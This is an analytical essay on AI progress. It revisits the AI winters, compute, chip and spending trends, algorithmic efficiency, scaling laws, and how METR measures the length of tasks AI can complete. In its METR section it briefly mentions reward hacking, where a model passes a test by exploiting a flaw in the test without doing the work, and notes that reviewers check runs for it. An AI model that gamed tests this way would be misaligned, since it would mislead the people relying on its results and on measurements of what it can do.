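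In the United States the pressure came from Congress. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, without formal competition or promised results. In 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding work that did not directly serve military needs. A five-year programme on speech understanding still ran to its planned end in 1976, when several groups demonstrated working systems, but the agency did not renew it. The roboticist Hans Moravec later recalled talk at the agency of teaching some researchers a lesson by cutting their two-million-dollar contracts to almost nothing. This is evidence that funding tightened, but it concerns only a handful of laboratories.

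The number of people interested in AI was rising quickly. Membership of SIGART, the AI interest group, roughly doubled in the four years before 1973 and nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978. Its growth rose from about 19% a year before Lighthill's report to about 23% a year after it. To check whether computing societies in general were booming, Haigh also looks at the ACM as a whole, which grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. By 1978, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

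One could object that computer science as a whole was expanding at universities, so almost any branch of computing would have gained followers. Haigh himself reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that American universities awarded 15,121 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1980–81, more than six times the 2,388 awarded a decade earlier.

Other signs also point to growth, although each is weak alone. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. Haigh found seven AI textbooks published from 1971 to 1977, and these made it easier for universities without a famous laboratory to teach the subject. In Google's collection of printed books, the phrase "artificial intelligence" stopped becoming more common for a few years in the mid-1960s, supposedly a golden age, but its use then rose steadily through the 1970s.

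Publication counts add little evidence about these years. *A brief network analysis of Artificial Intelligence publication* (2013) used the database of the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, and found that the number of AI publications per year "seems not much affected by the events". That remark is too general to be evidence against any particular winter.

Commercial use doesn't clearly support either account. MYCIN never went into routine use in hospitals, and the Singapore slide dates AI's start as an industry to 1980. So for most of the 1970s, Tan's "application" stage consisted of research on applications, with few customers, but there was also no AI industry to collapse.

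Peter Hart's career shows how the 1970s could be a winter for robotics at SRI, a research institute in California, while a boom in expert systems was beginning. He worked on a robot project at SRI until ARPA's funding for it ended. He then became known for PROSPECTOR, an expert system for geology, one of the three fields Tan names as successes. In 1983 he co-founded a company to sell expert systems.

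On balance, the evidence suggests that the field grew during the 1970s, despite severe cuts at some of its best-known laboratories. The evidence is stronger for growth in the number of people than in funding, and a complete record of grants could still show that the cuts reached further than Haigh thinks. But nothing he presents supports calling the 1970s a winter for the whole field.

### How long the second winter lasted

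Few people doubt that a slump followed the boom of the 1980s, but its end is hard to date. The two-winter account puts it in 1993, an odd year to choose for a recovery. The Fifth Generation project had ended in 1992, and the American Strategic Computing Initiative, a $1 billion programme begun partly in response, ended in 1993. Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, recalled that people still worried about a winter when she was president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), from 1993 to 1995. Attendance at AI conferences kept falling until about 1999.

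Haigh's two-decade slump fits better with how often people wrote about AI. According to Communications of the ACM, the phrase "artificial intelligence" was less than a third as common in books in 2010 as at its peak, and its use was still declining. There were also no AI researchers among the winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, between 1995 and 2010. But the award is a poor guide to when the field was thriving. No AI researcher won it between 1976 and 1993, which includes the whole expert-system boom, and Judea Pearl won in 2011 for work he had largely done in the 1980s.

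The decline may also have been mainly British and American. Haigh points out that AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. English-language histories rarely mention Korea, and a fuller international record could change the dates again.

A count of the words "artificial intelligence" also depends on what people choose to call their work. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes how companies renamed rule-based automation "business logic" in the 1990s, while neural-network researchers preferred to call their subject machine learning. The main neural-network conference started in 1987, the year the market for Lisp machines collapsed, and by the 2010s it was much larger than AAAI's meeting. Some of what looks like an AI winter was therefore a decline in the use of the name. The phrase's rise in the 1970s may also partly reflect naming choices,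 which is one reason to put more weight on SIGART's membership.

### Dating stages from papers and citations

Sorting papers by topic can avoid part of the naming problem. In *Characterising Research Areas in the field of AI*, Belfiore, Salatino and Osborne (2022) took 257,000 papers published between 1990 and February 2022 from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. They matched the papers to topics in a large classification of computer science and split them by year into seven periods. Within each period, they grouped related topics into themes, such as image recognition.

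They then gave each theme two scores, named after the sociologist Michel Callon. Centrality measures how strongly a theme's topics connect with topics outside it, and density how strongly they connect with each other. Both normally start from an index for each pair of topics:

e = c₁₂² / (c₁ · c₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the numbers of papers on each topic, and c₁₂ is the number on both. If 100 papers deal with neural networks, 50 with image recognition and 40 with both, e is 1,600/5,000, or 0.32. If only 10 papers deal with both, e is 0.02. A theme's centrality is the sum of its links to other themes. Its density is the sum of the links inside it, adjusted for the number of topics.

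A method that moves from specialist to general use should therefore gain centrality. Belfiore and colleagues found eight themes that shifted significantly, and attributed the shifts to events such as the deep learning revolution and the spread of internet-connected devices. This is good evidence that the content of AI research changed, but weaker evidence for any particular boundary between periods, because they fixed the seven periods before looking for changes. Their data also start too late to test for the first AI winter or the expert-system boom.

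*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) bases its dates on the growth of papers, authors and citations in five branches of AI. Citations grew slowly at first, began to accelerate after 2013 and grew especially fast after 2015, which the study attributes to successful applications. The acceleration after 2013 is close to Tan's starting date of 2011 and closer still to the ImageNet result of 2012. Some delay is expected, because other researchers need time to read a paper, do their own work and publish it.

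Citation totals exaggerate a boom. A field that publishes 1,000 papers a year with 30 references each produces 30,000 citations a year. If it grows to 2,000 papers, it produces 60,000, even if the papers are no more useful than before. Faster growth in citations is good evidence that more people were working on AI after 2013, but it doesn't measure how quickly their systems were improving.

### Will this boom end like the others?

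Garvy (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, divides the history using a scheme from Japan, where the AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo calls the present the third AI boom. Garvy likes the scheme because "the booms have always been followed by busts". Many people conclude that this boom will end in a bust too.

As a matter of counting, that conclusion rests on very little. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that a pattern will hold next time from the number of times it has held so far:

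P = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

Two booms have each ended in a bust, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 3/4 that another boom will end the same way. If Haigh is right about the 1970s, there has been only one general bust, and the estimate falls to 2/3. But the rule assumes no other knowledge of the cases, and people know a good deal about why the earlier booms ended.

A better version of the argument starts from those causes. At the AAAI meeting in 1984, while companies were rushing to hire anyone with a few months of AI experience, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case for the next five years. Strategic Computing would collapse because its self-driving vehicles failed, Japan's project would make no progress, start-ups would fail, big companies would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects. He called this unlikely. Haigh recounts in Communications of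 the ACM that much of it was happening by the end of the decade. DARPA gave up on its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing money elsewhere. McDermott had warned that excessive expectations were the danger. Whether that warning applies now depends on how far the conditions behind that bust still hold.

AI still depends on a few funders, but the funders have changed. In the 1960s one agency could deprive American AI of much of its funding by changing its rules, and in the 1980s much of the money came from governments worried about Japan. Haigh's 2025 article in Communications of the ACM, *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, describes the older AI as mostly academic and government-funded and today's as mostly commercial and investor-funded. Congress could no longer end the boom by cutting one agency's budget. But a small number of technology companies pay for much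 of the work, and they tend to follow one another. Haigh notes that Facebook, Microsoft and Apple all bet on virtual reality as a huge new market. If investors turned against AI, these companies could well cut back at about the same time.

Deep learning products are much less narrow than expert systems were, and this is probably the best reason to reject the analogy. Companies that bought expert systems to save on experts had to hire new experts to maintain them. DEC, the best-known success, had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems in 1989. Relational databases also began as bold ideas in laboratories and reached the market through start-ups at around the same time, but they became standard in business because the same product could serve almost any company. Deep learning is closer to the database in this respect, because its developers packaged it into services and code libraries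 that programmers could use with only a vague idea of how the algorithms worked.

A wider range of products also means that one can fail without harming the others. Amazon lost tens of billions of dollars on its Alexa devices and laid off thousands of workers, but investors kept funding generative AI. A failure on that scale in the 1980s would have hurt the whole industry, because nearly all of it sold expert systems or the tools to build them.

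Unmet promises are harder to judge. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that within much less than 25 years machines would be able to do any job in an organisation. In 2024 Elon Musk expected human-level general AI within one or two years, or by 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected it within four or five, or by about 2029. These promises are at least as large as the old ones, but the results have been very different. Haigh, who is no enthusiast, writes that from the 2010s neural networks "exceeded expectations in one application after another", whereas the older methods mostly failed outside the laboratory. The danger is that promises grow along with results. Moravec blamed the funding squeeze of the 1970s on researchers who felt they couldn't promise less in a new proposal than in the last one, and a company raising money at a higher valuation each year is under similar pressure.

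In his case against present-day AI, Haigh argued that ChatGPT only imitates reasoning. He gave it six versions of a well-known probability puzzle, each with a few words changed, and it gave the wrong advice every time. He also wrote that few if any companies had shown large savings from generative AI. These were fair observations about the models of 2024 but are poor evidence about those of late 2026.

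Haigh's financial argument is that investors can lose money by paying too much for a technology, even when it does what its supporters hoped. American railways transformed the country in the second half of the 1800s, but European investors lost money because they had paid for far too many of them. Cisco, which made networking equipment, briefly became the world's most valuable company in March 2000. When Haigh wrote, its sales and profits were higher than in 2000, but it was no longer among the 50 most valuable companies. This argument is the strongest reason to expect a bust. It differs from predicting an AI winter like the one in the 1980s, because it doesn't depend on the weaknesses of any model or require the technology to disappoint.

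A fall in share prices could still slow the technology down. The slump of the 1990s did relatively little harm to the methods that later succeeded, partly because they were cheap to develop. Pearl's work on probability was mainly theoretical, and IBM's speech researchers got much of their training text from 100 million words of legal documents the company had already transcribed for an antitrust case. OpenAI reportedly spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4 alone, and Haigh reported that developers expected the next generation to cost over $1 billion per model. Researchers could carry on with small models after a crash, as Pearl and others did after the last one, but the largest models need investors willing to keep paying for them.

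## Growth in computing power, money and efficiency

Training compute is one of the few quantities in AI with a record that goes back to the 1950s. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated it for 123 notable systems that learn from data, and found that it doubled about every 20 months until 2010 and about every 6 months after that. Yearly growth rose from about 1.5-fold, roughly the rate at which chips were improving, to about fourfold. This suggests that until 2010 researchers spent about the same on each system and got more compute for the money, and that afterwards they also spent more.

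Many papers don't report how much calculation went into training, so Sevilla and colleagues often had to work it out. One way is to count the arithmetic:

operations ≈ 2 × 3 × m × n × p

Here m is the number of multiply-and-add steps the network needs for one example, n the number of examples and p the number of passes through them. The factor of 2 is needed because each step is two operations, and the factor of 3 because correcting the weights takes about twice as much work as producing the answer. The network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 needed about 0.75 billion steps per photograph and went through 1.2 million photographs about 90 times, which gives 4.9 × 10^17 operations.

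The other way is to estimate the total from the hardware. The network ran for about five and a half days on two graphics cards, each with a top speed of 1.58 trillion operations a second. If the cards averaged a third of their top speed, the total is 5.0 × 10^17 operations. The one-third is a guess, so the close agreement between the two estimates is partly luck. For a program from the 1950s, counting the arithmetic is usually easier, because it requires only the program's size and the number of examples.

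When Sevilla and colleagues applied both methods to the same papers, the estimates differed by up to a factor of two. To allow for this, they refitted the trend 1,000 times, each time multiplying every estimate by a random number between ½ and 2. The 95% range for the doubling time was 17 to 29 months before 2010 and 4 to 9 months after. Errors of that size matter little because the computing power used in training grew about ten-billion-fold between 1952 and 2010. The small sample is a bigger concern, since the trend for those 58 years is based on 19 systems. The estimates also leave out trial runs, which developers rarely report.

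The compute record has one clear change of slope, around 2010, close to Tan's date for the start of the boom. It shows no AI winters, though 19 data points would be unlikely to reveal one. Sevilla and colleagues also proposed a third era, starting in late 2015 with AlphaGo, in which large companies trained models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as others and doubled it only about every 10 months. The researchers sorted models into this group by eye, chose a statistical threshold afterwards, and said they were not confident in the distinction.

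Choices like these can greatly change the estimated doubling time. An earlier OpenAI analysis of 15 systems found a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018, while another researcher put it at more than two years for 2018 to 2020.

Newer data suggest that the slower growth of the third era was mostly noise, as Sevilla and colleagues suspected it might be. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, the research institute Sevilla co-founded, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. At the fivefold rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months. The dashboard lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run. Epoch AI has little data on the leading companies' models after early 2025, so its estimate is less certain for the past two years than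 for the years before.

### Chips, data centres and electricity

Chip sales are easier to follow than training runs because chip makers publish financial accounts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts sales into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. The conversion divides a chip's top speed by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as 2.3 million H100s. For most of the estimates, the top of the 90% range is about twice the bottom.

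The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after ChatGPT. Extending the 2023 rate through 2024 and 2025 would have given a figure almost six times too high. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

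Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, and it must keep consulting a growing record of what it has already done. That takes fast memory as well as fast arithmetic, and raw computing power measures only the arithmetic. Newer chips explain much of the gap between the two growth rates. The rate for agents is more relevant to what people now do with AI, although it covers a single year.

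The largest data centres have grown faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100-equivalents. By November 2026 it was 1.5 million, at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. That doubling time is equivalent to 3.3-fold growth a year. The length of training runs has also grown, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Multiplying the two gives 4.6-fold yearly growth, close to the fivefold growth in training compute. The periods don't match exactly, but bigger sites and longer runs seem to account for most of the growth in training compute.

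Electricity use has grown more slowly than computing power because each generation of chips does more work per watt. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) studied 500 machines built since 2019 and found that performance doubled every nine months, while power needs and hardware costs doubled every year. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A gigawatt can power roughly a million American homes. By July 2026, AI computing worldwide was drawing tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Estimates vary partly because a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips.

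### Spending

Between the spring of 2023 and early 2026, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 70% a year. Performance per dollar has grown about 49% a year since 2023, mostly in a jump when Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived. Together, these give growth by a factor of about 2.5 a year (1.7 × 1.49), which matches the growth in chip sales. On a logarithmic scale, a little over half of that growth comes from higher spending and the rest from better chips.

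Forecasts of this spending have kept rising. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July. Spending by individual developers has grown faster still. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

These figures are good evidence that the resources companies put into AI are growing exponentially, but they don't show how quickly AI is improving. Spending could double because models are improving quickly, or because each further improvement costs more than the last.

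### Getting more from the same compute

Developers also need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency, and they measure it much less precisely than chips or money. The first three rows of the table use figures collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), with halving times converted to yearly factors. The last row comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares pairs of models that reach the same level with different amounts of compute, and calls its own method "quite unreliable".

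| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.4× (95% interval) |
| Training image classifiers | 2.5× | 1.4–8× (95% interval) |
| Running open models at a fixed science score | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× (90% interval) |
| Matched pairs of recent models | about 10× (median) | 2–400× (all pairs) |

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates of growth ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Over three years, the low estimate compounds to 27-fold and the high estimate to 216,000-fold, so a forecast that depends on this rate can vary enormously.

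Some forecasters multiply the efficiency gain by the growth in hardware to get "effective compute". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines better chips (1.5-fold a year), more investment (2.5-fold) and better algorithms into growth of about tenfold a year. Multiplying these rates is reliable only if efficiency would improve at the same rate regardless of growth in compute, and there is now fairly strong evidence that it wouldn't.

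In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the source of a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that an earlier study had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss (its error in predicting text). Most improvements cut compute by less than half. The separate savings, including the one from replacing an older design, multiply to 21.7-fold, but all the changes together saved only 7.9-fold because some of them fix the same problem.

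Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that save more compute as models get larger. The main one was the switch from LSTMs, networks that process text one word at a time, to transformers, the 2017 design behind nearly all of today's language models. In small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a transformer needed about an eighth of an LSTM's compute to reach an easy target, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. The other change was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. The researchers could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023, and these two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

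The largest models tested had only about 29 million adjustable weights, so the figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation. If that extrapolation holds, part of what people have counted as steady progress in algorithms came from companies running a few good ideas on bigger and bigger machines, and a slowdown in compute would slow efficiency gains too. The starting point also matters, because progress can look exponential when measured against an LSTM but is close to zero when measured against an early transformer.

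*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also attributes most of the gains at the frontier to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold. It estimates that algorithmic improvements shared among developers contributed a 7.5-fold gain. Efficiency varies more between individual developers, some of which need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same performance. Algorithmic improvements matter most below the frontier, where they let small models do what only large ones could do before.

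### Why exponential inputs need not give exponential results

Researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as compute grows. They describe the relation with a formula called a scaling law, which in its simplest form is

L = a · C^(−b)

L is the reducible loss (the part that more training can remove), C is the compute, and a and b are constants fitted to past models. Some loss always remains because nobody can predict every next word of a text.

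Suppose b is 0.05. Ten times as much compute then cuts the reducible loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) is about 0.89). Halving the reducible loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. If the total loss is 2.9 and 1.9 of that is irreducible, ten times as much compute lowers the total to about 2.79.

With compute growing fivefold a year, the reducible loss in this example falls by about 8% a year. This decline is also exponential, but the loss takes more than eight years to halve, while compute doubles every five months. Because each year's reduction is smaller than the last, a company could raise its spending exponentially for a decade and see its loss curve steadily flatten.

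Ability may keep rising as a loss curve flattens, because a small cut in loss could make the difference between failing and finishing a long piece of work. But the flattening does mean that exponential growth in compute isn't enough to infer exponential growth in ability. That relationship has to be measured by testing models, and for percentage scores it isn't exponential. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores achievable on six benchmarks with a given amount of pre-training compute. It modelled those scores as an S-curve in the logarithm of compute, so if compute grows exponentially, the best scores also follow an S-curve over time.

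### Was the faster progress since 2024 a one-off?

Since 2024, the length of tasks AI can complete and its combined benchmark scores have both risen about twice as fast as before, each measured on its usual scale. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that much of this came from companies expanding reinforcement learning very quickly from a small base, which they can do only once.

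Suppose a company uses 0.1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, and its total compute grows fivefold a year. (These figures are invented.) In the first year it can increase the compute for reinforcement learning a hundredfold and use only 2% of the total. Another hundredfold increase the next year takes the share to 40%. In the third year, using all its training compute for reinforcement learning would give only a 12.5-fold increase, and after that reinforcement learning compute could grow no faster than the total. If the rapid gains came from the hundredfold increases, those gains should fade once reinforcement learning takes a large share of compute.

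The post predicted that progress would begin slowing in 2026 and return to its earlier pace in 2027. The models would keep their gains, and after two fast years they could handle tasks about ten times as long as they otherwise would have. It also said that progress might speed up instead if AI tools made the companies' own research much faster.

By November 2026 the slowdown had not appeared in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. These models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Other models gained 6 points a year.

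A line fitted to two years of data can miss a change in the last few months, but probably not a large one that began in January. If the index had fallen back to its old rate of 6 points a year at the start of 2026, it would have had to rise about 19 points a year before then to average 14. That would be about triple the old rate, and the post found only a rough doubling. An early return to the old rate therefore looks unlikely, but a mild slowdown late in 2026 is still possible, as is the return to the old rate that the post forecast for 2027.

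The argument's arithmetic still holds, since no share can exceed 100%. But companies rarely publish what share of their compute goes to reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot tell how close they are to that limit. Other sources of progress may also have taken over. For example, OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their spending on coding agents about every month, according to Epoch AI, although this measures how much they use the tools rather than how much the tools help.

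### What could slow the inputs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year until 2030, the largest models will use about 3,000 times as much as those at the start of 2026. Analysts have estimated when several obstacles could prevent this growth.

| Limit | When analysts expect it to bind |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' own cash | About the third quarter of 2026 |
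| Useful length of a training run | About 2027 (90% interval 2025–2029) |
| Stock of good human-written text | Between 2026 and 2032 |
| Leading developers' room to take a larger share of the world's chips | Within a few years of 2026 |

The cash date is when the five cloud companies' capital spending, growing 70% a year, overtakes the cash from their operations, growing 23%. Epoch AI estimates that this will happen between the second and fourth quarters of 2026, depending on which years are used to fit the trends. Oracle had already crossed by the spring on these trends, while Microsoft would not until about the third quarter of 2028. All five remain profitable and can borrow or issue shares, which FactSet (2026) reports they are increasingly doing. This limit does not stop construction by itself, but it makes the boom more dependent on lenders and shareholders, which fits Haigh's warning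 about railways.

Training runs can't keep getting longer because a developer who takes too long finishes with outdated chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about nine months. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, if they can get them.

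Estimates of when developers will reach each limit vary most for text. Longterm Wiki's summary of Epoch's work puts the stock of high-quality text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers can supplement it with model-generated text, and reinforcement learning depends more on problems with checkable answers than on new prose. Running out of text would therefore probably hurt pre-training more than the methods behind the recent gains.

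Shortages of chips and power can't be tied to a single date because the main bottleneck in the supply chain keeps changing. In 2025 it was high-speed memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors, according to Epoch AI. Building a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years, so most of the largest sites of 2028 are already under way. Meta's Hyperion, the largest planned, should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Unless somebody builds a larger site first, the computing power of the largest data centre would double about every 11 months from Colossus 2 in November 2026 to Hyperion, instead of every seven.

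The last row of the table may be the most important. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had only 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Their share has been growing. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the chip industry does.

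To keep up fourfold growth from then on, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year. Starting from about $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Its dashboard, however, describes present trends as likely to continue through 2030. Both could be right if the leading developers still have room to expand their share until 2030, but the fourfold rate looks hard to sustain much beyond that.

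None of these limits implies a sudden stop in growth. If spending stayed flat and chips kept improving at their recent rate, annual sales of computing power would still grow by about half each year, close to the growth rate of training compute before 2010.

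## Measuring progress by the length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure how much work AI can do, rather than how much compute and money go into it. Unlike a percentage score, it has no maximum, because testers can always add longer tasks.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* to put very different models on one scale. An ordinary benchmark can't do that for long, because older models score near zero on a test hard enough for a new one. Kwa and colleagues instead ordered tasks by how long a skilled person takes to complete them, then looked for the length at which each model starts to fail more often than it succeeds.

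### How METR calculates a time horizon

The original set had 170 tasks. Seven were research-engineering problems of about eight hours each, and 97 were tasks in programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that took from one minute to about 30 hours. The other 66 were single steps that took 1 to 30 seconds, which METR wrote so it could also measure models from before 2023.

| Time for a skilled person | Task |
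|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from a list of four files |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, inferring the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster by writing code for graphics processors |

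METR finds these times by paying professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. The professionals have about five years' relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The 2025 paper used more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so attempts of 30 minutes and two hours average to one hour.

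Failed attempts don't count towards the average, and only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Excluding failures probably makes some hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that accounting for them would raise models' time horizons by 28 to 47%.

The models then attempt the same tasks. METR connects each model to software that lets it run commands and see the results, and now gives it six separate tries at each task. A program scores each try. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model passes by exploiting a flaw in the test without doing the work, and correct the scores where necessary.

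For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, p(t) is the model's predicted chance of success, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

The following data are invented. A model makes 90 attempts at each of three task lengths.

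| Task length | Successes | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80 of 90 | 8 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 60 of 90 | 2 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 30 of 90 | 1 to 2 |

From each row to the next, the task length quadruples and the odds of success fall to a quarter, so the odds halve each time the length doubles. They are 2 to 1 for a one-hour task, so they would be 1 to 1 for a two-hour task. The model's time horizon is therefore two hours, even though nobody gave it a task of that length. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, which correspond to a 30-minute task.

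Real results are less tidy, so METR uses the curve that makes the observed successes and failures most likely. It also gives less weight to each task in a group of similar ones, such as crosswords of different sizes, because a model that can do one can usually do the others.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's time horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. Suppose four models come out six months apart, with horizons of 15, 30, 42 and 120 minutes (also invented). These horizons are 0, 1, 1.5 and 3 doublings above the first model's. The best-fitting line rises by 0.158 doublings a month, so one doubling takes about 6.3 months.

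This method makes the growth rate more reliable than the individual time horizons. If METR's professionals were all half as fast, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the human times were treated, while an error as large as the usual difference between two people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that grew with task length would be more serious, because it would change the doubling time.

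### What a two-hour time horizon means

When models succeed at a two-hour task, they typically finish it several times faster than a person would, partly because they can often write a program in one go.

A model with a two-hour horizon is more likely to succeed at some two-hour tasks than others, rather than having an even chance at each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore help with only some of the tasks it failed.

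METR also requires a long task to be one connected piece of work. One example is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one.

Even with this rule, task length is an imperfect guide to difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

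### From 50 minutes to a working week

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues reported results for 13 frontier models released since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best at the time, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. The time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months over the whole period, and possibly faster since 2024. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at recovering from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

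The seven-month figure did not depend on the very short tasks. When the researchers left those out, the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period. They also tried the method on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of programming problems with human time estimates, and found exponential growth too, with a shorter doubling time. They suspected that the estimates for its easier problems were too low, which would make progress look faster.

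Extending the trend gave a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Kwa and colleagues argued that such forecasts could be roughly right even if the measurements were far off. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, models would need 3.3 more doublings to reach the same point, adding just under two years at seven months per doubling.

METR updated its original set of tasks in January 2026 because models were getting close to the top of the range. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total to 228, and revised 53 others that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

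The new set changed the trend even though most of its tasks were old. Estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. These revisions shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, raising estimated yearly growth from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold with no change in the models. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

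Timing people on long tasks remained difficult and expensive. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. Having three people each attempt a hundred 40-hour tasks would take 12,000 hours, nearly five times as long as all the timing for the 2025 paper.

The new tasks were hard enough to test the best models for only a few weeks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the model could do nearly all the tasks, and that few were long enough to show where it began to fail. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly resampling its tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve. When only a few tasks are hard enough to affect the estimate, leaving out one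 or two can change it substantially.

| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 12.5 |

The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or more than two years of progress at seven months per doubling. The measurement still shows that the model was very capable, but it can hardly show how much better it was than Opus 4.5.

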